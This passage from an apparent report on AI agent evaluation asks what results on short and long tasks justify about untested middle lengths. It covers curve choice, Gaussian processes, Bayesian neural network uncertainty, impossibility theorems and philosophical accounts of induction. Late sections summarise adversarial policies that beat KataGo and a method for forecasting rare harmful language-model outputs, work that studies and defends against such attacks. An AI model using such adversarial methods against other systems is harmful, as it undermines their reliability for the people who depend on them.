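| Logistic | 2.197 | −1.386 | 0.613 | 4.54 | 93 min | 46% |
| Cauchy | 3.078 | −1.376 | 0.691 | 5.12 | 139 min | 54% |

The Cauchy curve crosses nearly twice as late as the straight line. If the client asks whether the agent is more likely than not to complete a 2-hour task, the answer is yes under the Cauchy curve and no under the other two.

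The end results can't show which of the three curves is right, because all three pass exactly through both points. The straight line gives impossible rates above 100 percent for tasks shorter than about 2 minutes, but it could still be accurate within the gap. The logistic is right if each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, here about 0.62, but no result in the gap shows that it does. If the end results were equally far from 50 percent, such as 80 percent at one end and 20 at the other, all three curves would cross 50 percent halfway along, at 52 minutes. This agreement wouldn't confirm the estimate, because it would only reflect the curves' symmetry about their crossings.

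Results from inside the gap could help distinguish the curves. At 45 minutes, the straight line gives 57 percent, the logistic 62 and the Cauchy 75. Distinguishing 57 percent from 75 percent at conventional error rates takes nearly 60 tasks of that length, as many as the evaluator has run in total.

### Standard errors that shrink in the gap

The estimates so far don't account for sampling error in the end results. If the evaluator fits a logistic curve and includes this error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crossing runs from about 30 minutes to nearly 5 hours. That range easily includes the estimates from the other two curves, so with only 60 tasks, sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice of curve.

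Increasing the sample to 4,000 short tasks and 2,000 long ones, with the same lengths and pass rates, shrinks the logistic interval to between 83 and 104 minutes. It now excludes both 75 and 139 minutes, although no one has tested a task between 8 minutes and 8 hours. The extra tests reduce the sampling error but provide no evidence that the curve is logistic.

Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, describe this as a general weakness of conventional methods, which choose a model and then calculate uncertainty as if that model were certainly right. They point out that in an ordinary regression, the standard error of a prediction depends on its distance from the average of the data, whether or not any observations are nearby. When the data form two clusters, that average can fall in the gap between them. In the running example, the average log length of the 60 tasks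 corresponds to 22 minutes. A straight-line regression therefore has its smallest standard error there, about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 at the short end and 8 at the long end.

That calculation is correct when the relationship is known to be a straight line, because results at both ends help to fix the line's middle. If the shape is unknown, the middle of the gap should be among the least certain places.

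### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process avoids committing to one curve. It starts with a probability distribution over many possible curves and then gives more weight to those that pass near the results. The spread of the remaining curves at an untested length is the uncertainty there. The main ingredient is a kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two points go together. A common choice is

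k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. Points much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same value, while points several length scales apart are almost unrelated. (Cho and colleagues write b for 2ℓ².)

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard formula for the variance at an untested point x*:

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

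The first term is the variance before any tests. The second is how much the tests reduce it, where k* holds the kernel values between x* and each tested point, K holds those between each pair of tested points, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include the test results, so once the evaluator has fixed the kernel and the noise, the variance depends only on where the tests were. The uncertainty in the gap is therefore the same whether the results at the two ends match or are opposed.

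To apply this to the 2-hour question, the evaluator can model the log-odds of success, which keeps the rate between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the 95 percent range at every length is 2 to 98 percent before any tests, and the two end results are exact. The table shows the resulting range at 2 hours for four length scales, measured in doublings of task length.

| Length scale | Correlation between 2-hour tasks and the long group | Central estimate | 95 percent range |
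|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 0.04 | 48% | 2 to 98% |
| 2 doublings | 0.46 | 37% | 2 to 95% |
| 4 doublings | 0.82 | 42% | 10 to 82% |
| 8 doublings | 0.95 | 45% | 33 to 58% |

The client can learn practically nothing about 2-hour tasks from the 60 tests if the length scale is one doubling, but can get a fairly precise answer if it is eight doublings. The test results are the same in every row, so the length scale alone accounts for the difference.

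The evaluator could choose the length scale that makes the observed results most probable, and software often does this automatically. Cho and colleagues offer an implementation that has no such settings for the user to choose. But tasks in the same end group are at most two doublings apart, and tasks in different groups are nearly six or more apart, so there is no evidence about how results vary over the distances in between. If an agent's success hardly changes within either group, the fitted length scale may be long, which makes the range in the gap narrow even if all the change happens there in one steep drop. Using a fitted length scale assumes that success varies in the gap much as it does within the ends.

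Cooper Lorsung's thesis, *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), gives an example where that assumption fails. He samples inputs between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4, and generates outputs from two functions, x³ and x³ + 20·exp(−x²)·sin(10x). The second function adds a wave that fades with distance from zero. At the edges of the gap, the wave is never larger than about 0.4, far below the noise's standard deviation of 3, but near the centre it reaches almost 20. The functions are hard to tell apart using data from the two ends, so a length scale suited to the plain cubic would give a narrow range of predictions in the gap and miss the wave.

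Lorsung counts the adjustable length scale as an advantage because it lets an expert build in what they know about the problem. That is reasonable if the expert knows something about how quickly success changes, and the length scale at least makes the assumption visible. An evaluator can report the answer for several length scales to show the client how much it depends on that choice.

### Neural networks with no extra uncertainty in the gap

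An approximate method can also lose uncertainty that its own assumptions imply, as researchers found with Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures its uncertainty. Calculating the exact distribution is impractical for most networks, so a popular approximation, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent.

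Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the shortcut on noisy points from a sine wave. The inputs fell in two separate clusters, so predicting between them was a bracketing inference. They compared four ways of approximating the distribution, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The mean-field network's error bars were about as narrow between the clusters as on the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact answer, gave narrow error bars on the data and wider ones between the clusters. So did the linearised Laplace approximation, a much older technique that trains the network normally and then treats its output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. A fourth method, which used bell curves but let the weights depend on each other, also gave wider error bars between the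 clusters, though its error bars on the data were slightly too wide. The network was the same each time, so the mean-field approximation caused the overly narrow error bars between the clusters.

The failure occurs because the weights vary independently. Many curves pass through both clusters and bend at different places in between. For a curve to bend somewhere else and still pass through the data, several weights have to change together so that their effects cancel out at the clusters. If the weights vary independently, any variation that spreads the curves in the gap also spoils the fit on the data, so training removes it.

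In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019), the authors turned this into a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The easiest case is Monte Carlo dropout, another popular shortcut, which switches units off at random. If aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i and wᵢ is the weight on its output, the variance of the prediction is

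Var(w₁)·ReLU(a₁(x))² + Var(w₂)·ReLU(a₂(x))² + … + a constant.

Each squared term is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so it never curves downwards. The same is true of a sum of such terms with positive multipliers, so between any two points the sum is never higher than at the higher of the two. The uncertainty in the gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the two end uncertainties. For the mean-field method, the limit is the sum of the two end variances, and the proof covers only points on certain lines, such as those on a line through the origin that are closer to the origin than either end. Both limits hold whatever the prior or the training procedure.

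The proof doesn't apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues show that for any continuous pattern of predictions and uncertainties, some network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match it arbitrarily closely. In practice, training didn't find such networks. Along a line joining two clusters, the standard deviations from the mean-field and dropout methods were often about a tenth of those from an exact Gaussian process equivalent to a very wide network. Extra layers didn't help. Even when the researchers started a network with the right pattern of uncertainty, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

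They also tested using these uncertainties to choose which data to collect. They started with 5 random records from a set of 11,934 on naval propulsion plants, then 50 times added the record with the most uncertain prediction. The Gaussian process's typical test error was 0.04 with this method, compared with 0.12 when records were added at random. The one-layer mean-field network's error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 at random. The network chose no records from many of the clusters, including all the clusters nearest the centre. An evaluator who used such a network's uncertainties to pick new tasks could keep testing the two ends and never test the middle.

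### Gap splits on real data

Researchers usually test a model on randomly chosen records, which lie among the training data. Foong, Li and colleagues introduced gap splits to test a model on a middle range left out of its training data. They sorted each dataset by one input feature, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for every feature in nine standard datasets, then compared the scores with those from random splits.

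The score is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true answer. A higher score is better, and a confident wrong prediction lowers it a lot. The table gives the average scores on three of the datasets for networks with one hidden layer and the same type of unit. Each cell lists the random-split score, then the gap-split score.

| Method | Wine | Energy | Naval |
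|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.99, −0.97 | −1.12, −104.5 | 5.48, −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.97, −0.96 | −0.82, −100.2 | 5.79, −385.3 |
| Dependent weights | −0.99, −1.01 | −1.76, −9.2 | 3.37, 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.97, −0.96 | −0.82, −6.5 | 6.40, −15.7 |

If the prediction is bell-shaped, the mean-field score of −385 on the naval data implies that typical errors were about 28 times the standard deviation the network gave. With ReLU units, the mean-field score was −1,962. The method's scores on random splits had not indicated that it would do this badly.

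On the other seven datasets, the mean-field scores fell by about half a point at most. In most of these datasets, then, the middle third was similar enough to the outer thirds for predictions to carry over, so the method lost little by having no extra uncertainty in the gap. It did badly only where the middle behaved differently and the extra uncertainty was needed.

Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace was the only method to do well on random splits and avoid catastrophic failure on gap splits. That seems too favourable given their naval results, where its score fell from 6.4 on the random splits to −15.7 on the gap splits, while the network with dependent weights scored 2.2 on the gap splits. But that network did worse on many of the random splits, so neither method was best throughout.

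### What later work has found

A method can score well in the gap because its predictions there are right, even if its uncertainty doesn't rise. Lorsung therefore measured how much each method's uncertainty rose in the gap, using six gap splits from three of the same datasets. He counted a gap as detected if the average rise was at least one standard deviation above zero. By that rule, a Gaussian process detected four of the six gaps and a variational network only one. A plain ensemble, which trains several ordinary networks and compares their predictions, detected five. Lorsung's own method, which trains a network's features to support curves that differ from one another away from the data, also detected five. None of the nine methods he compared detected the gap in the number of rooms per dwelling in the Boston housing data. So even exact calculation with a Gaussian process doesn't ensure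 that uncertainty rises wherever data are missing.

Lorsung also trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, using only faces of people under 30 or over 40. Its uncertainty was 27 percent higher on people aged 30 to 40 than on the training data, and 2 percent higher on new faces from the ages it was trained on. When he trained it only on men, its uncertainty was 168 percent higher on women. At least in this one network, uncertainty rose much less when the training data lacked the middle of a range than when it lacked a whole category.

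Newer approximations have done better in simple tests. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) uses 40 points from the plain cubic, with the same gap between −2 and 2. Among the variational methods, one that preserves dependencies between a network's layers came closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and gave good uncertainty estimates in the gap. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reports the best results on both random and gap splits for a method that combines several approximations, but its gap splits leave out only the middle 10 percent of the data, an easier test than leaving out a third.

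Image classifiers allow a similar check. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) blends images of two different handwritten digits in varying proportions. Averaged over all 45 pairs of digits, the uncertainty of one version of its network was lowest near the two real images and highest near the midpoint.

The mean-field problem persists. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points after removing a square from the centre. The mean-field network gave uncertain predictions in the square, but it attributed the uncertainty to overlap between the two classes, which more data cannot reduce, when the cause was missing data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated the two causes. Yet the methods' scores were indistinguishable, at 0.049 and 0.047 on a measure of squared error in the predicted probabilities. An evaluator who looked only at such a score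 would have no reason to prefer either method, but one who relied on the mean-field network would wrongly conclude that more tests in the middle would not help.

Haußmann and colleagues also discuss conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of the error bars around its predictions. These error bars are guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate, with hardly any assumptions about the model. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the past ones, and it holds on average over those cases, not at each input. Error bars set on 4-minute and 11-hour tasks therefore carry no guarantee for 2-hour tasks.

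Researchers still use gap splits to compare methods. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies them to eight of the standard datasets and adds an artificial test in which the training points form three tight clusters on a line from 0 to 10. The true curves in that test come from a Gaussian process with a length scale of one, so the correct uncertainty between the clusters is known in advance. Someone evaluating an AI agent has no known length scale for how quickly success changes with task length.

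## When can no finite set of tests settle what lies between?

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that when an evaluator cannot justify monotonicity or smoothness, running more tests often does not make up for it. They study when results on some tasks support a conclusion about a whole family of tasks, while assuming as little as possible about the system. The answer depends largely on whether the conclusion concerns the system's average performance or its performance in every case.

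### Tasks, capabilities and protocols

In this framework, an item is a single question, prompt or situation. A task is a way of drawing items at random, together with a judge that turns the model's output into a result such as a pass or a fail. Some tasks contain only one item. In arithmetic, for example, each pair of numbers to be added can be its own task. A task family is the full set of tasks the evaluator wants to make a claim about, and it may be infinite.

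A capability is any summary of how the model does across the whole family of tasks, such as its average or worst result. A model has or lacks a capability whether or not anyone has measured it.

The evaluator knows the task family in advance but cannot look inside the model. An evaluation protocol specifies how to choose finitely many items and how to turn the results into an estimate. It may choose items at random, base later choices on earlier results, and use items from outside the family. It succeeds if, for every model in some stated class, its estimate is within a tolerance ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

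In the running example, the client's family is the set of 2-hour tasks, and the protocol is 40 short tasks and 20 long ones. A bracketing inference is a protocol whose items all come from outside the family. The framework permits this, but the protocol must still give the right answer for every model in the class.

### A hidden run of failures

Wu and colleagues' main impossibility result concerns models that definitely pass or definitely fail each case. Suppose there are 2^20 (1,048,576) cases, each labelled with a 20-digit binary number. The evaluator can run at most 1,000 tests and wants to estimate the number of failures to within 128.

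Suppose a coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets. If the coin lands heads, the model never fails. If it lands tails, the model fails on 257 consecutive cases, starting at a random place, and passes all the others.

Suppose first that the evaluator chooses tests by a fixed rule. The rule may take earlier results into account, but as long as every result is a pass, it always leads to the same 1,000 cases. Each of those cases falls inside the run for at most 257 of the million or so possible starting places. The chance that any of them hits the run is therefore at most about

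1,000 × 257 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.245.

If all the tests miss the run, the evaluator sees 1,000 passes, just as with the model that never fails, and so must give the same estimate for both models. An estimate of 128 failures or fewer is at least 129 too low for the model with 257 failures, and any higher estimate is more than 128 too high for the model with none, so every estimate is outside the tolerance for one of the two. Over the coin toss and the placing of the run, the evaluator therefore fails at least 0.5 × 0.755, or about 38 percent, of the time.

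Choosing tests at random does not help, because a random protocol amounts to picking one of many fixed rules by lot, and each of them fails at least 38 percent of the time. There must then be some particular model on which the random protocol fails at least that often. In general, if T is the number of tests, M the tolerance and 2^n the number of cases, no protocol can be right with probability 2/3 for every model when

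T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^n / 4.

An evaluator who can do more tests can do better. If they knew that any failures fell in a single run of 257 consecutive cases, they could be sure of finding the run by testing every 257th case, which would take 4,080 tests. But the number of cases doubles with each extra digit. With 40 digits instead of 20, a billion tests would still miss the run at least three times out of four.

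Wu and colleagues place the run at random among all the cases, so a test anywhere has some chance of hitting it. Their construction also implies a stronger conclusion about bracketing inferences, which they do not draw. If the cases are ordered by task length, with the run inside the gap and every test in one of the two end groups, the chance of hitting the run is zero however many tests there are.

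Task-level monotonicity, which means that a model that passes one case also passes every easier case, would rule out the hidden run of failures. A single pass on the hardest case would then prove that the model passes all million cases. If it failed that case, about 20 more tests, each halving the remaining range, would find where the failures begin.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) offers a way to decide whether such evidence is good enough for a particular decision. It groups together all the systems that would produce the same record. The record settles the decision only if the same action is right for every system in the group. A buyer who needs a model that never fails should accept one of the two models above and reject the other, so 1,000 passes do not settle that decision. A buyer who can tolerate 257 failures in a million should accept both, so for that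 buyer the passes are enough.

### Why a limit on the model's size does not help

If models can be arbitrarily large, some model will match any finite set of test results and behave in any given way on the untested cases. Wu and colleagues prove their result for models of limited size, where tests might seem sufficient because a small model has no room for a long list of exceptions. Their models are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND and OR, and a circuit's size is its number of gates.

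A circuit might have to be large to fail on 257 scattered cases, but it can be very small if the cases are consecutive. It then only has to check whether the case number is at least a and at most b, and the number of gates needed to compare two binary numbers is proportional to their length.

Tests can fail to settle the question even when they far outnumber the model's parts. Two 20-digit binary numbers, or 40 digits in total, are enough to specify the run, and the evaluator in the example used 1,000 tests. Those tests are not enough because each pass rules out at most 257 of the million possible runs, although 25 observations per unknown digit would be plenty in many other problems.

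The proof covers only circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers (the type of network behind current language models), but they have not proved any.

### Averages are easier to certify

The two models in the proof differ on only 0.025 percent of cases. An evaluator who draws 1,000 cases at random from the full range and sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, which is true of both models. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive exact tests for claims of this form, that a model does something dangerous less often than some threshold rate. The evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about how the model works, and only has to draw the test cases at random from the cases that the claim is about.

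Conformal prediction has a similar divide, because its error bars are guaranteed to contain the true value at a promised rate only on average across inputs. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), error bars that kept that rate for each individual input, with equally few assumptions, would have to be infinitely wide on average. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) reaches a related result about stable learning algorithms, whose predictions barely change when the training data change slightly. When data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability that works for every algorithm.

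Average performance across the full range is still weak evidence of performance on 2-hour tasks, since they may be a small part of that range. The client needs an average for 2-hour tasks alone.

### Several averages from one set of tests

Wu and colleagues use "environment" to mean a distribution of cases, such as one client's mix of work. Suppose an evaluator wants the model's average result in each of m environments. They can test each environment separately, but if the environments share cases, they can use one set of tests for all of them.

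Let q(z) be the probability that the evaluator's test distribution produces case z, and p(z) the probability that an environment does. The evaluator draws tests from q and multiplies each result by p(z)/q(z). For example, if the tests cover four types of task equally and a client's work is split evenly between two of them, results on those two types get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. The weighted average is a correct estimate for that client, but it is noisier than an ordinary average because fewer results count and each counts for more.

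The chi-squared divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

χ²(p‖q) = the sum over all cases z of q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

For the client above it is 1, since every weight is exactly 1 away from 1. The chi-squared radius V of a set of environments is the largest divergence among them, once the evaluator has chosen q to make that largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

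(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate the averages for all m environments to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The radius is 0 if all the environments are identical and m − 1 if no two of them share a case. Between these extremes, it can be far smaller than m − 1. For example, if each environment is spread evenly over some half of a common pool of cases, the radius is at most 1, however many environments there are. At a δ of 5 percent, the formula's value less than doubles when the number of such environments rises from 10 to 1,000. Wu and colleagues also show that the dependence on V is unavoidable for protocols of this type, as long as no environment gives far more weight than q to cases that are extremely rare under q. They leave open whether this condition is necessary.

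Their method can cover infinitely many environments between two extremes. Suppose each case is a list of 20 yes-or-no features, and each environment makes every feature a "yes" with the same probability θ. Every feature is then a "no" at θ = 0 and a "yes" at θ = 1. Two environments whose θ differs by at most 0.00125 are so similar that no model's average can differ between them by more than 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who wants an accuracy of 5 points can therefore estimate the averages for 801 evenly spaced values of θ and use the nearest one for any value in between. This bridges the gaps by relying on an assumption about the test distributions, which the evaluator knows, rather than about the model. It works only because the tests cover the whole range, since tests at θ = 0 and θ = 1 alone would try just two of the million possible lists.

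### When the middle has no cases in common with the ends

In the running example, the short, 2-hour and long tasks are three environments with no cases in common. Their chi-squared radius is 2, so the theorem still guarantees an estimate for each, with a factor about three times that for a single environment. But the guarantee applies only if the test distribution includes 2-hour tasks.

If the evaluator tests only the two ends, q(z) is zero for every 2-hour task, and the weight p(z)/q(z) requires dividing by zero. The divergence is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee about 2-hour tasks, however many tests are run. Including a small share of 2-hour tasks is not much better. If they make up 1 percent of the tests, the factor rises from 3 to at least 100.

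No protocol can avoid this without further assumptions. To prove it, Wu and colleagues consider environments that each contain a single case, and a model whose success rate in each is slightly above or slightly below one half, with a separate coin toss deciding which. Results from one environment then give no information about any other, so the evaluator has to run on the order of 1/ε² tests in each one. If the agent's success on 2-hour tasks were likewise independent of its success on tasks of other lengths, the client could learn nothing about 2-hour tasks from the 60 results at the ends.

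### Parity, where a few tests are enough

An evaluator can again make worst-case claims if they know enough about the pattern that failures must follow. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model fails exactly when an odd number of the digits in some fixed set of positions, possibly empty, are 1.

If the set is empty, the model never fails. Otherwise, changing any one of the chosen digits turns a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. The cases therefore form pairs with one failure each, so the model fails on exactly half of the cases. A model with any failures has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. A parity rule cannot produce a small number of failures, so the hidden run is impossible here.

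However, the tests have to come from the whole range. Parity shows why, though Wu and colleagues do not mention this. Suppose the chosen positions are the first two digits. Both digits are 0 in the lowest quarter of the numbers and both are 1 in the highest quarter, so the model passes every case in those quarters. In the half between them, exactly one of the two digits is 1, so the model fails every case. Even an evaluator who knew that the model's failures follow a parity rule would see no failures if they tested only the lowest and highest quarters, although the model fails half of all cases.

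### Nobody builds models to hide their failures

The theorem requires a protocol to work for every model in a class, including ones nobody would ever train. One objection is that this standard is too strict, because in practice an evaluator only needs a protocol that works for the models training actually produces.

An evaluator can reasonably infer from good results at both ends that a model will also do well in between, but the inference rests on an assumption about models in general, that training seldom produces one that does well at both ends and badly in between. Results at the ends cannot support this assumption, because they are the same for models that do well in the middle and models that do badly there. Support has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of similar models throughout the range or an understanding of how training works.

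The best general argument for the reply is that training favours simple rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, examine older theorems showing that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Almost all of those problems are patternless, whereas real data have enough structure to compress well. Neural networks also favour structure. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even networks with random weights did so. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this is why one kind of network can learn so many unrelated tasks.

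Favouring simpler rules is a good answer to the worry that a model might fail on an arbitrary scatter of cases. It is much less convincing against a hidden run of failures, because "fails between a and b" is a simple rule too. Suppose every extra binary digit in a rule's description halves its probability. A particular run takes 40 digits to specify, which makes it about a trillion times less probable than "never fails". But there are about half a trillion possible runs, so together they are about half as probable as "never fails", before counting the digits needed to state the general form of the rule. Passes at the two ends rule out none of the runs inside the gap. An evaluator who wants to dismiss them needs a reason specific to the tasks.

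Experiments with repeated training also count against a strong form of the reply. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Within each application, they compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models did equally well on held-out data of the kind they had trained on, but their results often diverged on stress tests designed to probe other conditions, even though nobody had designed any of the models to fail. If the stress tests had only been harder, all the models' scores should have dropped by similar amounts.

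Sometimes a model trained with one random seed succeeds and the same model trained with another fails completely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found results that split into two clusters across seeds, including on artificial tasks where a model must handle inputs of new lengths. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model. Capabilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required (attention is the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use). So even if one model does well on 2-hour tasks, an evaluator cannot be sure that a new model with the same design and training data will too.

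Training is not always so erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found performance on standard language tasks largely stable across random seeds, which supports the reply for the tasks people usually test. But in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found that separately trained models agree sooner and more reliably when predicting frequent words than when predicting infrequent ones. They did not study whole tasks, but if the same holds for those, the reply would be weakest for tasks that are rare in training.

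Someone may look for a model's failures even if nobody built it to fail. KataGo, for example, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, which succeed even though amateurs can beat them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) puts the win rate of one such strategy at 97 percent. KataGo's average strength did not protect it against an opponent who could choose the positions. If users can choose an agent's tasks, its average performance on typical tasks may be the wrong thing to certify.

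Inferring untested behavior from a finite set of tests works best where researchers state the regularity they rely on and then check it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harmful answers that might appear only after many more prompts than a developer can test. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce the harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and fitted a line to the ten highest estimates on a suitable scale. Using 900 prompts, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

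The method relies on near misses. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts is evidence that a worse prompt may exist. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Neither condition holds for the gap when the evaluator has tested only the two ends of a range of task lengths. The evaluator has not sampled 2-hour tasks, and a model that fails only between a and b produces no near misses outside that range.

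## What do philosophers say justifies a conclusion about the middle?

Results at the two ends cannot rule out failures that occur only in between, so an evaluator needs a reason from outside those results to conclude anything about the middle. Philosophers have proposed several, including facts about how people classify things and facts about the subject under study. Most were writing about induction in general, so their accounts need some adapting before anyone can judge what they would justify about 2-hour tasks.

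### Hume's missing shade of blue

The best-known philosophical example of a missing middle case comes from David Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume divides perceptions into impressions (vivid experiences such as sensations and emotions) and ideas (the fainter images of them in thought). He holds that every simple idea (one without separable parts) first comes from an impression that it copies. For example, he thinks nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

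He then describes an exception. Someone who has seen colours of every kind except one shade of blue is shown all the other shades of blue, arranged from deepest to lightest. Hume says this person will notice a gap, because the shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbouring pair. He believes the person could also imagine the missing shade. Hume dismisses the case as too unusual to change his general principle, and repeats the example in almost the same words in his later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*.

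The example is an exception to Hume's principle only if a shade is a simple idea, which a reconstruction from the University of Arkansas treats as the key premise. If the mind could mix the missing shade from its neighbours, the idea would be a compound of earlier impressions, which the principle allows. Hume dismissed the case easily, but *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* argues that it may show that his empiricism rests on a mistake.

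Whoever is right about that, the person has only imagined a colour, and hasn't learned whether anything in the world has it. The shade's place in the order also fully determines how it looks. A 2-hour task has a place in an order too, and an evaluator can easily imagine an agent working on one, but the task's place doesn't determine how often the agent succeeds. In the notation of the earlier sections, Hume's observer needs to supply x, whereas the evaluator has x and needs f(x).

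Hume makes a more useful argument about the middle in passing, when he explains why each shade must produce its own distinct idea. A continuous series of shades can connect any colour to a very different one. If no shade differed from the next, the colours at the two ends would have to be the same. When an AI system has opposite results at the two ends, the same reasoning supports the weakest claim about them, that the success rate changes somewhere in between, and it doesn't rely on anyone's imagination.

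### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people generalise using some words and not others. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or that is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue.

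The same problem arises with task lengths. A task is "outer" if it takes a skilled human less than 15 minutes or at least 8 hours. The agent with matching ends passed 95 percent of its short tasks and 90 percent of its long ones. Those results fit equally well with the claim that it passes at least 90 percent of tasks of every length and the claim that it passes at least 90 percent of outer tasks but fails all the others. Every task in the two end groups is outer, so thousands more results from the same lengths would not favour either claim.

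Goodman argued that what looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts with. He was answering the complaint that "grue" is artificial, and one could give the same answer to the objection that "outer" is artificial because it joins two separate ranges. Suppose evaluators had always recorded whether an attempt "prails", meaning that it passes an outer task or fails any other task. They could then describe the agent with a dip as one that nearly always prails, without mentioning length. But they would have to mention both 15 minutes and 8 hours to describe an agent that nearly always passes.

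Goodman called a predicate projectible if people can reasonably extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. He thought this depended largely on entrenchment, meaning how often people had used the predicate in earlier predictions. People have often made predictions with "green" but never with "grue". By this standard, the evaluator should prefer the claim about tasks of every length to the one that uses "outer", because people have not used "outer" in earlier predictions.

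This supports inferring the middle from matching ends, but much of the relevant practice comes from predictions about people. Someone who can do both 10-minute and day-long jobs can usually do 2-hour ones, but the evaluator wants to know whether that also holds for an AI agent. The cut-offs in "outer" might have a cause, unlike the arbitrary date in "grue". For example, if a developer had trained an agent only on very short and very long tasks, "outer" would be a sensible word for what the agent had practised.

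When results at the two ends differ, entrenchment does not help locate where the change happens. One evaluator might claim that success drops at 20 minutes and another that it drops at 3 hours. Both claims use the same familiar words, so neither is more projectible.

### Convex properties

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a theory of concepts that would exclude "outer" without relying on past use. As Schockaert and Prade (2013) describe it in *Interpolative and extrapolative reasoning in propositional theories*, the theory places things in a conceptual space with one dimension for each basic quality. For colours, the dimensions are hue, saturation and intensity. A natural property such as red occupies a convex region of the space, so anything between two red points is also red.

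One reason to expect convexity is that people may classify things by how close they are to a typical example, or prototype. If q lies between p and r, its distance d from any point x satisfies

d(q, x) ≤ the larger of d(p, x) and d(r, x).

If two colours are both close to a typical red, any colour between them is close to it too. "Outer" fails the convexity test because a 4-minute task and a 10-hour task are both outer, but a 2-hour task, which lies between them, is not.

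If the tasks an agent can solve form a convex region, good results at both ends imply good results in between. The idea extends to success rates if, for every percentage, the lengths at which the agent reaches that percentage form an unbroken range. Then

f(x) ≥ the smaller of f(a) and f(b).

For the agent with matching ends, convexity puts the 2-hour success rate at 90 percent or more, the same lower bound as monotonicity. But convexity is a weaker assumption, since it also allows an agent to do best on 1-hour tasks and worse on both shorter and longer ones. An evaluator who only needs to exclude a dip can assume convexity without claiming that longer tasks are always harder. With opposed ends, convexity is less informative than monotonicity, because it gives a lower bound of 20 percent and no upper bound.

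"Solvable by this agent" is probably not a natural property in Gärdenfors's sense. His theory is about the properties that people's words refer to, and nobody has grouped tasks around a typical task that this agent can solve. The property would be convex if the agent failed only when a task exceeded one of several fixed limits, such as the number of files it can handle or the amount of text it can read, because the solvable tasks would then fill a box, which is convex. Even then, a 2-hour task might exceed a limit that no tested task does, so it would not lie between the tested tasks.

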